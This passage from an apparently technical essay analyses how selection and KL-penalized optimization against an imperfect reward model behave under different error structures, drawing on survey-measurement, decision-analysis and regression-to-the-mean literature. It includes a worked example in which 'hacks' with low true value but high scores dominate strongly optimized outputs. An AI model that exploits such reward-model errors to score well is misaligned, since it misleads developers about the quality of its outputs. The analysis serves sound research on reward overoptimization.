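At the same threshold, the average V is much higher with Berkson error than with classical error, but much of the difference arises because far fewer outcomes pass. The classical score at a threshold of 2 and the Berkson score at a threshold of 1 both admit 7.9% of outcomes, and the average V is 1.32 in both cases.

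Halving the classical score turns it into the Berkson score. The halved score ranks outcomes in the same order, so a developer who keeps the top 1% gets the same outputs with either score. Under a KL penalty, halving the score has the same effect as doubling β.

So changing the units can make the error depend on the true value. At true value v, the halved score's error averages −v/2, so an outcome with a true value of 3 scores 1.5 on average. Theorem 6's conclusion still holds, because threshold selection depends only on how the score ranks outcomes. For the threshold theorems, it is enough that some strictly increasing function of the score has an independent error. So even though a calibrated score's error depends on V, the theorems' conclusions may still hold for it.

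When errors are heavy-tailed, rescaling can't turn a score with classical error into a calibrated one. If the classical error has a power-law tail and V is normal, the regression curve rises at first and then falls back towards E[V]. A calibrated version of the score therefore has to rank some outcomes with very high raw scores below others with moderately high ones, and Theorem 5 doesn't apply to it because of this change in ranking.

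### Shrinkage and the optimizer's curse

Decision analysts met the same problem in comparing investments and projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for any given true values, the chosen alternative tends to be worth less than its estimate.

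*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples and gives a short proof that the error for the chosen alternative averages zero or more. Let a be the chosen alternative and b the truly best one. The estimate for a is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of a is no higher than that of b. So the error for a is at least as large as the error for b, which averages zero because the true values alone determine which alternative b is. The proof makes no assumptions about tails and doesn't need the errors to be independent of the true values.

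If three alternatives all have a true value of zero and the errors are independent standard normals, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten alternatives, it averages 1.54. Real differences between the alternatives reduce this overestimate. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, the best alternative has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the highest estimate exceeds the chosen alternative's true value by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler first reported this average as 0.22, then traced the mistake to an error in their simulation and published a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

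Their remedy is to choose by E[V | U = u] instead of by u. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, then uses Bayes' rule to compute the average true value at each estimate. With normal errors this multiplies the estimate's distance from the prior mean by λ, so statisticians call it shrinkage. It turns error around the true value into error around the estimate. Smith and Winkler call their reason for doing this "proper conditioning", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The revised estimates are unbiased given the original estimates, which the decision maker knows, while the original estimates are unbiased given the true values, which she doesn't know.

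When every estimate has the same prior and equally noisy normal errors, shrinkage lowers expectations without changing the choice. It changes the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Another comment under the post gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50, and nine others have labels that may be off by up to 19 coins. All nine hold 45 coins, but the highest label among them is 60, so a naive chooser takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

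After describing the remedy, Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. One answer is hierarchical modelling, which estimates the prior from the whole set of alternatives. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both did this. Hierarchical modelling doesn't remove the difficulty, however. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026), who developed a method for correcting the results of selected experiments and tested it on data from Meta, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. Their method shrinks each experiment's estimate by its own factor to reduce that sensitivity. They present it as more robust but don't claim that it is free of assumptions.

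Assuming that a proxy's error is independent of true utility can be worse than choosing a slightly wrong prior. In the earlier example, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for poor ones. Suppose an analyst knows that half the answers are good and knows the overall distribution of errors exactly, but assumes that this distribution is the same for both kinds. For an answer that scores 5, her shrinkage formula gives a 76% chance that it is good, when the true chance is 1.5%.

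Rare, large errors cause problems even when independence holds. Suppose V and the error are independent standard normals, except that one output in 10,000 gets an error with a standard deviation of 10. An analyst who doesn't know about these large errors would estimate V by halving each score.

| Raw score | Average V if there were no gross errors | Actual average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
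| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.12 |

The analyst's calibration is almost perfect up to a score of 4 but badly wrong at 8. Only one output in 47,000 scores that high, so if she checked 10,000 random outputs against their true values, she would have an 81% chance of seeing none that did. Strong optimization selects exactly those outputs, so it relies on the calibration at scores where random checks provide little data.

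### Which kind of error a reward model has

Real measurements often mix the two kinds of error. In simulations of air pollution exposure, *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* assumed that 43% of the error for fine particles was classical and 57% was Berkson. A reward model's error is probably also a mix, and how developers train the model affects the proportions.

The simplest case is a model fitted by least squares to accurate ratings of V. Suppose training finds the minimum of E[(V − U)²] under the base policy, and suppose the model is at least free to rescale and shift all its scores, as a network with a linear last layer is. At the minimum, no rescaling or shift can reduce the loss any further. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

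E[V − U] = 0 and E[ U · (V − U) ] = 0.

The error then averages zero and is uncorrelated with the score, so

Cov(X, V) = Cov(X, U − X) = −Var(X).

Hyslop and Imbens found the same pattern in survey answers. If an imperfect reward model is fit by least squares and its error has finite variance, the error therefore can't be independent of the true value. This holds even for a model of quite limited capacity.

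Full calibration requires the stronger condition that E[ g(U) · (V − U) ] = 0 for every bounded function g. This holds if the model can transform its scores in any way that would reduce the loss. A model that can only rescale and shift its scores gets the overall slope right but may still be far off at the extremes. In the example with gross errors, the best rescaling multiplies every raw score by about 0.498. A raw score of 8 becomes 3.98, but the average true value at that score is 0.12.

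A larger network could learn the bend, but the training signal for it is weak. Correcting every score above 8 would lower the mean squared error by only about 0.2%, because so few outputs are affected. With a finite training set, that improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

When data are limited, noisy labels have the opposite effect to least squares, because a flexible model partly memorizes the noise. In the extreme case, it reproduces a single rating for each training answer, so its score there is the true value plus the rater's noise. This is classical error if the noise is independent of V. Regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its data, counteracts this by shrinking scores towards the average. With unlimited data, noise that averages zero for each answer cancels out, and the model still learns to predict V. But if raters make systematic mistakes, such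 as overvaluing long answers, more data makes the score a better prediction of their ratings, and calibration to the ratings doesn't guarantee calibration to V.

Developers also rarely train reward models on numerical ratings of quality. They usually show raters two answers, A and B, and fit the model so that the chance of a preference for A is

1 / ( 1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)) ).

Only the difference between scores matters here, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing and the data can't determine a zero point. The scores are also on a different scale from V. A difference of 1 means that raters choose A 73% of the time, however large the gap in quality is. If raters became more careless, the same gap would produce a smaller difference in scores. If they always agreed on the better answer, the best-fitting difference would be infinite.

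A missing zero and an arbitrary scale do little harm by themselves. They prevent a score from being read literally as an amount of true value, but they don't change the ranking of answers to a given question, and a different β can compensate for a different scale. A bend in the regression curve is the more serious problem, and pairwise data are weak evidence about it at the top. Scores 4.6 apart correspond to a 99% preference and scores 6.9 apart to a 99.9% preference, so 1,000 comparisons distinguish the two gaps only by whether raters choose the lower-scoring answer about ten times or about once.

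A score is also calibrated only for a particular population. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* describes classical error as that of an ideal radiation meter, whose readings scatter around the true dose in the same way in any group of people. Berkson error depends on the group. In the normal example, the halved score is calibrated for outputs with an average true value of 0. If the developer moves to harder questions, where the average is −1 with the same spread, the true value of outputs with a given halved score is on average half a unit below that score. The original score's error is independent of the true value in both cases.

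Selection by score alone doesn't cause this kind of drift, but training that stops short of the KL-penalized optimum can. When it does, calibration on the reward model's training data is no longer evidence about the trained policy's outputs.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to build reward models "whose errors are in directions orthogonal to human preferences", so that high-scoring answers don't have lower true value. If "orthogonal" means uncorrelated with V, a model fitted by least squares can't have such errors unless it is perfect. But zero correlation is too weak a goal, because any score that is positively correlated with V can be rescaled to achieve it without changing which answers score highest.

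A more direct remedy is to label the outputs with high scores. Computing a score takes much less effort than judging an answer carefully, so a developer can score millions of outputs and label only the top ones. In the example with gross errors, she would need to score about 4.7 million outputs to find 100 above 8. Their average true value would be about 0.14, against an average rescaled score of 6.8, and 100 accurate labels would be more than enough to detect the difference.

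## Error correlated with the true value

Independence can fail because the average error, E[X | V], rises or falls with the true value. For example, a reward model might overrate poor answers and underrate good ones. Researchers usually measure this dependence with a covariance or a correlation. If the average error is linear in V, which is the simplest case, the dependence barely affects the theorems.

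### The normal case

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out what happens when V and X are jointly normal with mean zero. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X and c for their covariance. Then, for large m,

E[V | U > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The score has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with V is a + c. When V and the score are jointly normal, the expected value of V given the score is linear in the score, with slope (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). When m is large, most outcomes that score above m are only slightly above it, so their average true value is about m times that slope.

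The lemma's assumption that a > b is stronger than necessary. True value grows with m whenever a + c is positive, and a > b guarantees this because a covariance can't exceed √(ab) in absolute value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between V and U among the selected outcomes tends to zero, roughly as

(a + c) · √(a + b + 2c) / ( m · √(ab − c²) ).

When a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, V and U have a correlation of 0.89 over all outcomes. Among the top 0.13% of outcomes, where U is at least three standard deviations above its mean, the correlation is only 0.47, yet the average true value is still 2.9 standard deviations above its mean.

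The correlation falls because the selected scores are close together. Scores above m spread over a range of about (a + b + 2c)/m, while the spread of true values at each score stays the same. So the developer can learn little from the proxy about which of the selected outcomes is best, although the proxy is no worse at predicting true value in general.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination of a vanishing correlation and a rising true value "benign Goodhart", which is one of four classes.

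| Class | Correlation of V and U above the threshold | Average V above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Positive at every high enough threshold | Tends to the highest possible V |
| Benign | Tends to zero | Tends to the highest possible V |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the highest possible V |
| Strong | No condition | Tends to the lowest possible V |

The classes overlap, since the normal case meets the definitions of both no Goodhart and benign Goodhart. Its correlation is positive at every threshold, even though it tends to zero. The weak class is also very broad, covering both Theorem 5 and the earlier examples in which selection with heavy-tailed errors permanently raised or lowered the average V. For most purposes, the limit of E[V | U > m] is more informative than the label.

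### Why covariance changes so little

When V and X are jointly normal, one can always split the error into a multiple of V and a remainder W that is independent of V:

X = (c/a) · V + W, with Var(W) = b − c²/a.

The score is then

U = kV + W, with k = 1 + c/a.

If k is positive, dividing every score by k leaves the ranking unchanged and gives V + W/k, whose error is independent of V. Theorem 6 then applies, so strong selection raises V without limit. The covariance came only from the scale of the score, as it did for the halved score in the earlier normal example.

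If k is zero, the score is pure noise and selection has no effect on V. If k is negative, which means c < −a, higher scores go with lower true values, and selection lowers V without limit. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the correlation between score and true value is −0.35 over all outcomes. A developer who compared the scores of a hundred random outputs with their true values would almost certainly notice the negative correlation.

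The KL-penalized optimum behaves the same way. Weighting jointly normal outcomes by e^(U/β) shifts the mean of V by its covariance with U divided by β, so the average true value is (a + c)/β. As β goes to 0, this average goes to infinity if k is positive and to minus infinity if k is negative.

### Whether negative covariance helps

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that negative covariance between error and true value V raises the expected true value of the selected outcomes. They reason that if errors tend to be low where V is high, an outcome needs a higher V to reach a given score.

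This is correct for a fixed threshold, under their assumption that a > b. The derivative of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) with respect to c is

(b − a) / (a + b + 2c)²,

which is negative when a > b. If the error varies more than the true value does, positive covariance is what helps, and if a = b the ratio is ½ whatever the covariance.

But a fixed threshold is an odd basis for comparison, because covariance also changes the spread of the scores. With a = 4 and b = 1, 0.13% of outcomes pass a threshold of 6 when c = −0.5, and 0.72% pass when c = 0.5. The outcomes selected under negative covariance are better partly because fewer pass the threshold.

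A developer who generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the best 1% cares about the gain at a fixed selected fraction. That gain is proportional to

(a + c) / √(a + b + 2c),

which is the correlation between U and V times the standard deviation of V. The order of the three proxies then reverses.

| Covariance c | Variance of the score | Average V per unit of threshold | Gain factor at a fixed fraction | Average V of the top 1% |
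|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4.66 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.79 | 4.77 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.84 | 4.90 |

The comparison at a fixed KL divergence depends on the same factor. The KL-penalized optimum has divergence d = (a + b + 2c)/(2β²), and substituting for β gives a gain of √(2d) times the factor in the table.

The differences stay small over the whole range that c can take. The factor is lowest at c = −b, where it equals √(a − b), or 1.73 in this example, compared with 2 for a perfect measure of V. So whatever the covariance, the developer loses at most about 13% of the gain from selecting on true value itself.

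The lowest point is at c = −b, which is the covariance of a calibrated score. This follows from holding the error variance b fixed. Among all rescalings of a score, the calibrated one has the smallest error variance. So if an uncalibrated score has the same error variance as a calibrated one, part of its error comes only from its scale, and it must rank outcomes better.

If we instead hold the variance of the independent noise W fixed, a higher c means a larger k. The signal is then stronger relative to the noise, so positive covariance always helps selection. Whether covariance helps or hurts therefore depends on what else changes with it.

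### Linear dependence with heavy-tailed noise

Now let W be heavy-tailed and still independent of V. (Correlation alone no longer guarantees such a split once the variables aren't normal, so this is an assumption.) The score is again U = kV + W, and Theorem 5 applies with kV in place of V, provided that kV has a clearly lighter tail than W. It gives

E[kV | U ≥ t] → E[kV], and so E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] for any k other than zero.

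Strong selection again ends with no gain, however strongly the error is correlated with V. Even a negative k does no lasting harm.

In the earlier example with a noise tail of x⁻³, three extra points of true value raised the chance of passing a threshold of 1,000 by less than 1%. If k = 2, so that the error grows by one unit for each unit of true value, the increase is still less than 2%. Doubling k has the same effect on the ranking as halving the noise. Doing either raises the threshold at which the average V starts to fall back but doesn't prevent the fall.

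This also holds when the average error is nonlinear. Suppose the score is s(V) + W, where s(v) is the average score at true value v and can be any function. At a high threshold t, P(W ≥ t − s(v)) is nearly the same for every v, because W's tail is so flat that shifting the threshold by s(v) barely changes the probability. The tail weight is therefore 1 everywhere. If V and s(V) are both light-tailed and W has a power-law tail, the average true value returns to the base policy's level.

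### When the average error bends

Kwa and colleagues suggest dependence as the answer to a puzzle. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowered true utility. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed, and light-tailed, independent error shouldn't cause such a decline. (They also mention the possibility that a better search would reveal heavy tails.)

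Linear dependence with a positive k can't be the explanation, because true value would then keep rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi write in their abstract that when goal and discrepancy are both light-tailed, "dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect". Their proof covers only jointly normal variables, and the broader claim is false. In the earlier example of good and poor answers, all the errors were normal, but strong selection kept almost only poor answers.

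Average error alone can also break the result if it isn't linear. Keep the noise W normal and independent of V, and let s(v) again be the average score at true value v. The density of V among the outcomes that pass is proportional to

f(v) · P(W ≥ t − s(v)).

A normal tail falls so fast that any difference in s eventually outweighs any difference in f as t grows. If s is highest at a single true value, selection concentrates on that value.

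Suppose V is standard normal and the average score equals V up to V = 2, then falls as steeply as it rose. This could happen if the best answers look unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Only 2.3% of outcomes lie beyond the peak. At a threshold of 10, an outcome with V = 2 is about 5,500 times as likely to pass as one with V = 1 or V = 3. As the threshold rises, the average V among outcomes that pass tends to 2, so the reversal limits the gain but doesn't cause a loss.

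Selection does harm when the outputs with high average scores are bad. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a hack, with a true value V of −4 and an average score of 6. For all other outputs, V is standard normal and the average error is zero. The noise is standard normal for every output.

| Threshold | Outputs that pass | Share of hacks among them | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 13 | 0.1% | 1.31 |
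| 4 | 1 in 410 | 4% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,500 | 29% | 0.72 |
| 6 | 1 in 16,000 | 82% | −2.71 |
| 8 | 1 in 440,000 | 99.7% | −3.97 |

The proxy works well up to a threshold of 4, but by 6 most of the selected outputs are hacks. The covariance between error and true value in the whole population is only about −0.004, so it gives almost no warning of this.

The KL-penalized optimum turns just as sharply. Hacks make up 2% of its outputs at β = 1 and 69% at β = 0.5.

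The limit as t goes to infinity is still the favourable one, because V has no upper bound among ordinary outputs, and the best of them outnumber the hacks again once the threshold passes about 18. At a threshold of 20, the average V is about 10. However, fewer than one output in 10³⁶ reaches even 18, so the limit is irrelevant to any selection that a developer could carry out by sampling.

### Earnings surveys checked against payroll records

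Measuring how errors vary with true values in practice requires a second source that is close to the truth. For decades, economists have been able to compare the earnings people report in surveys with what employers report to the government. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001) note in *Measurement error in survey data* that most discussions of measurement error assume that errors are uncorrelated with the true value.

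In *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, Bound and Krueger (1989) tested that assumption with the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. They matched the answers of 2,924 men and 465 women to Social Security payroll records for 1976 and 1977, and treated the records as true earnings. They measured earnings in logarithms, so an error of 0.1 is roughly 10%.

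For men in 1977, true earnings had a variance of 0.529, the error had a variance of 0.116, and their covariance was −0.104, which gives a correlation of −0.42. Men with high earnings tended to report too little and men with low earnings too much, a pattern economists call mean reversion. For women, the covariance was only −0.005, a correlation of about −0.03.

In the notation above, the men's figures give k = 0.80, so reported earnings rise by 0.80 for each unit of true earnings. The men's reports have a correlation of 0.88 with their true earnings, and the correlation would have been 0.91 if the errors had been the same size but uncorrelated with true earnings. The difference is small, so someone who used the survey to find the highest earners would do almost as well either way.

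The men's reports are also nearly calibrated, since c is close to −b. A man who reported one unit more than another had, on average, 0.97 units more in the records. We would expect this if people answer with their best estimate, as Hyslop and Imbens suggested.

These figures depend on joint normality, which Bound and Krueger assumed because the records were capped at the maximum taxable income. The errors they observed were not normal. About 12% of the men and 14% of the women reported their earnings to the exact dollar, more than 40% were within 2.5% of the recorded amount, and the tails were thicker than a normal distribution's. A covariance describes such errors poorly in the tails, where strong selection would depend on them most.

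Most later studies that treated the records as correct also found mean reversion. *Measurement Error in Earnings Data in the Health and Retirement Study*, for example, found a negative correlation between error and true earnings when it compared older workers' answers with their tax forms.

The finding depends heavily on treating the records as correct. Suppose a record is R = V + e, where e is noise independent of both V and the survey error X. A researcher who takes R for the truth computes the survey error as U − R, and

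Cov(U − R, R) = Cov(X, V) − Var(e).

So noise in the records makes the survey error look negatively correlated with the truth even if it isn't. In the men's figures for 1977, noise with a variance of 0.104, a fifth of the variance in the records, would account for the whole covariance. Nearly all the error would then be in the records rather than the survey.

Bound and Krueger knew of this possibility and gave reasons to doubt it. Women's errors showed almost no negative covariance, and nothing suggested that the records were more accurate for women. The results for men were also similar when the sample included only those with a single employer, whose records should be the most reliable.

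More recent work has mostly contradicted them. Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, found that mean reversion largely disappears when the model allows for errors in the records too. Hyslop and Townsend (2019), in *Earnings Dynamics and Measurement Error in Matched Survey and Administrative Data*, found it only when they assumed the records were correct. *Reconciling Reports*, which applies a more general version of Kapteyn and Ypma's model, finds no mean reversion in survey errors and concludes that the survey was more reliable than the records.

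Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak (2025), in *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, show both results in the same data from 1996 to 2019. When they took the records as correct, reported earnings rose by 0.77 to 0.88 for each unit of recorded earnings among men and by 0.80 to 0.90 among women. When they replaced each person's record with a prediction from education, experience, race and city size, which removes noise in individual records, the slope rose to about 1 for both sexes. In a separate model that allows for errors in both sources, roughly 35% of the records contained some error and another 5% belonged to the wrong person. They suspect the main cause is income that employers don't report.

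The evidence that survey errors are negatively correlated with true earnings is therefore weaker than it looked in 1989. The same problem arises when researchers estimate a reward model's error by subtracting a gold reward from the model's score. The gold reward is a stronger reward model's score or a verified result, used in place of V. If it is noisy, that noise alone will make the estimated error look negatively correlated with true value.

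## Errors whose size depends on the true value

Covariance describes how the average error changes with the true value. In the earlier example of good and poor answers, the average error is zero for both kinds, so the covariance is zero. The errors still differ in spread, and under strong selection the spread can determine the outcome.

### Which answers get the large errors

In that example, the normal errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers (V = 1) and 2 for poor ones (V = 0). Two variations assign the standard deviations differently. In the first, the good answers have the larger errors. In the second, each answer is equally likely to have either standard deviation, whatever its quality, so the error is independent of V.

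| Threshold | Average V, larger errors on poor answers | Average V, independent error | Average V, larger errors on good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 0.82 | Above 0.9999 |

All three cases have the same distribution of true values, the same distribution of errors and a covariance of zero. A developer who knew this still couldn't tell whether a threshold of 4 would leave almost only good answers or almost only poor ones. Light tails and unbiased errors therefore don't guarantee by themselves that the answers above a threshold will be good.

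A KL penalty doesn't change this, as the effective scores calculated earlier show. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) reaches a similar formula and notes that the error can dominate the selection as the penalty weakens.

How soon the spread matters depends on how much it differs. Let d be the gap in true value between good and poor answers, and let their errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₀, with s₀ the larger. Both kinds pass equally often, so that selection has gained nothing, when the threshold is

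d / (s₀ − s₁)

standard deviations above the good answers' average score. With a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, that is one standard deviation, which 16% of answers exceed. If the poor answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it is two, which 2.3% exceed. At 1.25 it is four, or about one answer in 32,000, and at 1.1 it is ten, or about one in 10²³. Someone who picks the best of 100 answers can therefore ignore a small difference in spread.

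*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models are oversensitive, because they give different scores to equally good answers, and that this variance is harmful. The variance does weaken selection, because some of the pressure goes into choosing among equally good answers. But average V keeps rising in the independent column, even though equally good answers get very different scores there too. With normal errors, this result reverses only if the variance is larger for worse answers.

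*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in hiring and college admissions. In its model, two groups of candidates are equally good on average, and the estimates of their quality are unbiased but noisier for one group. If fewer than half of the candidates get places, picking the highest estimates favours the noisier group. Taking the same fraction of each group always gives a better selection than picking the highest estimates.

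In one case that Emelianov and colleagues plot, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 for 40% of candidates and 0.2 for the rest. Selecting the top 15% of all estimates gives the noisier group 80% of the places, and the selected candidates' average quality is 0.70 above the average for all candidates. The gain is 1.11 when the top 15% of each group is selected, and 1.25 when all candidates are ranked by E[V | U = u], computed separately for each group.

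Selection never does harm in their model because a candidate's group carries no information about quality, which makes the error independent of quality overall. Setting separate thresholds also requires the developer to know which group each candidate belongs to. If the groups are the good answers and the poor ones, a developer who could tell them apart would not need the score. Separate thresholds help only where the noise varies with something visible, such as an answer's topic or length.

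### A proxy that is exact for the best outcomes

The counterexample of Kwa and colleagues has the same structure over a continuous range. Only outcomes with V between −1 and 1 have any error. As the selection threshold rises, the average V of the selected outcomes tends to 1, but at the thresholds a developer might use, the average is lower and doesn't rise steadily.

| Threshold | Share passing, error only in the middle | Average V, error only in the middle | Average V, same error everywhere |
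|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.57 | 2.09 |

At a threshold of 1, accuracy at the extremes helps, because every outcome with V above 1 passes and none with V below −1 does. At a threshold of 4, it hurts, because only one outcome in 32,000 has V above 4, while one in 55 has V in the noisy range between −1 and 1 and still passes.

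The KL-penalized optimum has the same limit, because the regression curve levels off at 1.

Kwa found the example worrying because it never makes the error larger. Independent error of the same size gives an unlimited gain, and reducing it to zero for the best outcomes removes most of that gain. He concluded that success under independence is fragile and comes "for the wrong reason", since it requires the proxy to overrate excellent outcomes as much as middling ones. The last column of the table supports this conclusion: outcomes that pass a threshold of 10 have an average V of 2.1 and an average error of 8.4. These outcomes are much better than average, but their average score would be well below the threshold without the error.

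Accuracy about the best answers is enough only if worse answers can't reach their scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in training under a KL penalty, a reward model that correctly ranks the best 10% of answers gives nearly optimal results at a moderate divergence, even if it misgrades all the others. The paper assumes that each answer's score is a fixed function of its quality and that scores have the same distribution as qualities, so if the best tenth of answers hold the top tenth of scores, no other answer can score that high. This result doesn't conflict with the counterexample, where the proxy scores the best 16% of outcomes perfectly but middling outcomes with large errors still outscore them.

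A bounded score can provide this. Suppose a grader checks an answer against ten criteria, and the answer's true value is its probability p of passing each one, independently of the others. The number of passes varies most when p is 0.5 and not at all when p is 0 or 1, so the noise is again largest in the middle. But an answer gets full marks with probability p¹⁰, which is 35% for p = 0.9 and 0.1% for p = 0.5. Demanding full marks therefore favours the best answers, because a middling answer can at most tie with them. (A trick that fooled the grader on all ten criteria at once would break the independence between criteria, and with it the protection.)

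### Errors in proportion to the true value

Many estimates are products. To estimate the value of a project, someone might multiply the number of people it would reach by the benefit to each, and errors in the two factors then multiply as well. The score is

U = V · Y,

where V is positive and Y is an error factor, independent of V, that averages 1. The error in the usual sense is X = V · (Y − 1). It averages zero at every true value, but an outcome that is twice as good has errors twice as large.

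If Y has a power-law tail with exponent α, so that P(Y > y) falls like y^(−α), an outcome with true value v passes the threshold t when Y is at least t/v. For large t,

P(Y ≥ t/v) ≈ v^α · P(Y ≥ t).

The true value v hardly affects the chance of passing a very high threshold when the error is additive and independent. If the error is multiplicative, doubling v multiplies that chance by 2^α, however high the threshold.

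Averaging both sides over V gives Breiman's lemma, which *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (2018) traces to a 1965 paper by Breiman:

P(VY > t) ≈ E[V^α] · P(Y > t).

Some condition on V is needed because the approximation for a single v could fail when v is comparable to t. The version in *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) requires V to have a finite moment of some order slightly above α. *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) shows that if we only have an upper bound on the tail of Y, the same argument gives an upper bound on the tail of the product.

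The lemma counts the outcomes that pass. To find their average true value, apply it a second time with each outcome weighted by its own V. The total true value of the outcomes that pass is then about E[V^(α+1)] · P(Y > t), and dividing by their number gives

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V^(α+1)] / E[V^α], as t → ∞.

This limit is above E[V] unless V is constant. It also follows from the earlier covariance formula, with a tail weight proportional to v^α.

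If V is lognormal and its logarithm has standard deviation σ, the average true value of the selected outcomes approaches E[V] · e^(ασ²) as selection gets stronger. With α = 2 and σ = 1, this limit is about 7.4 times the original average, and the median selected outcome is better than 97.7% of the original population. With α = 3 and the same σ, the limit is about 20 times the original average. Additive independent error with the same tail would give no gain in the limit.

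That contrast appears only at very high thresholds. Let V be lognormal with a median of 1 and σ = 1, and let P(Y > y) be 1/(4y²) for y above ½. In the additive version, every outcome has the error that an outcome of average true value has in the multiplicative version. At a threshold of 50, selection raises the average V by a factor of 7.2 with multiplicative error and 6.6 with additive error. At 1,000 the factors are 7.4 and 1.01, but only about one outcome in 540,000 passes with multiplicative error and one in 1.5 million with additive error. A developer who selected the best of a few thousand outcomes could hardly use the gain to tell which kind of error the proxy had.

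The limit is finite only if V has a sufficiently lighter tail than Y. If V has a power-law tail with exponent γ, then γ must exceed α + 1, the same threshold as in Theorem 5 for additive error. For γ between α and α + 1, the distribution of V among the selected outcomes converges to one with an infinite mean, so the average V grows without limit. For γ below α, the true values dominate the tail of the score and the lemma in its usual form fails. *Asymptotics of randomly weighted sums without moment conditions of random weights* (2026) extends the lemma to some cases in which E[V^α] is infinite.

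Proportional error is one point on a range. If X = V^p · Z, where Z is independent of V and has a power-law tail with exponent α, the same reasoning for a lognormal V gives a limit of

E[V] · e^(pασ²).

With α = 2 and σ = 1, the average after selection is 2.7 times the original if errors grow with the square root of V (p = ½), and 37% of the original if they shrink at the same rate (p = −½).

The error factor might also depend on V. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector and its applications* (2024) extends the lemma to dependent factors. If very large values of Y are g(v) times as likely at true value v as overall, then under suitable conditions the weight on each outcome changes from v^α to v^α · g(v). The gain disappears if g(v) falls like v^(−α), and becomes a loss if g falls faster.

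A KL penalty is still unsafe here. *Foundations of regular variation on topological spaces* (2025) proves in a very general setting that the product has the same tail exponent as Y. The score is therefore heavy-tailed, and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. If V is light-tailed, Corollary 1 also applies.

### Independence depends on the units

Taking logarithms of U = V · Y gives

log U = log V + log Y.

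On the log scale, the error is log Y, which is independent of the true value V. On the original scale, the error is X = V · (Y − 1), which depends on V. The proxy is the same in both cases, and it ranks outcomes in the same order because logarithms preserve order. Whether the independence assumption holds therefore depends on the scale we use to measure value and score, as well as the proxy.

When the true value V takes more than one value, the proxy's error can be independent of V on both the original and logarithmic scales only if the error is zero. If the error is independent on the original scale, scores have the same spread at every true value. If it is independent on the logarithmic scale, their spread is proportional to the true value. Both can be true only if the spread is zero, which means the error is constant on each scale, and an error that is constant on both scales must be zero.

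Taking logarithms also shows why the gain from multiplicative error is finite. If Y has a power-law tail, log Y has an exponential tail, because P(log Y > x) falls like e^(−αx). An exponential tail is the borderline case between Theorems 5 and 6, and the exponential weight on each outcome is e^(α log V) = V^α.

The choice of units can reverse a conclusion. Let log V and log Y be independent standard normals. (Y then averages more than 1, but rescaling it wouldn't affect the ranking.) On the original scale, the error is subexponential and V has a clearly lighter tail, so every condition of Theorem 5 holds except independence. Anyone who overlooked the dependence would predict no gain from strong selection. On the logarithmic scale, value and error are light-tailed and independent, so Theorem 6 applies and the gain has no limit. Taking the top 0.1% of scores multiplies the average V by 8.6,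 and taking the top one in a million multiplies it by 26.

Unlike threshold selection, a KL penalty is sensitive to the choice of scale, because the optimum depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. If training uses log U instead of U, the optimum weights each output by

e^(log U / β) = V^(1/β) · Y^(1/β).

The second factor cancels because Y is independent of V. For a lognormal V, the average true value becomes E[V] · e^(σ²/β). With a power-law Y, the optimum exists only for β above 1/α, so the gain has the same upper limit, e^(ασ²), as under threshold selection. Taking the logarithm therefore gives the objective a maximum it otherwise lacks, and the gain there can be nearly as large as under the strictest threshold.

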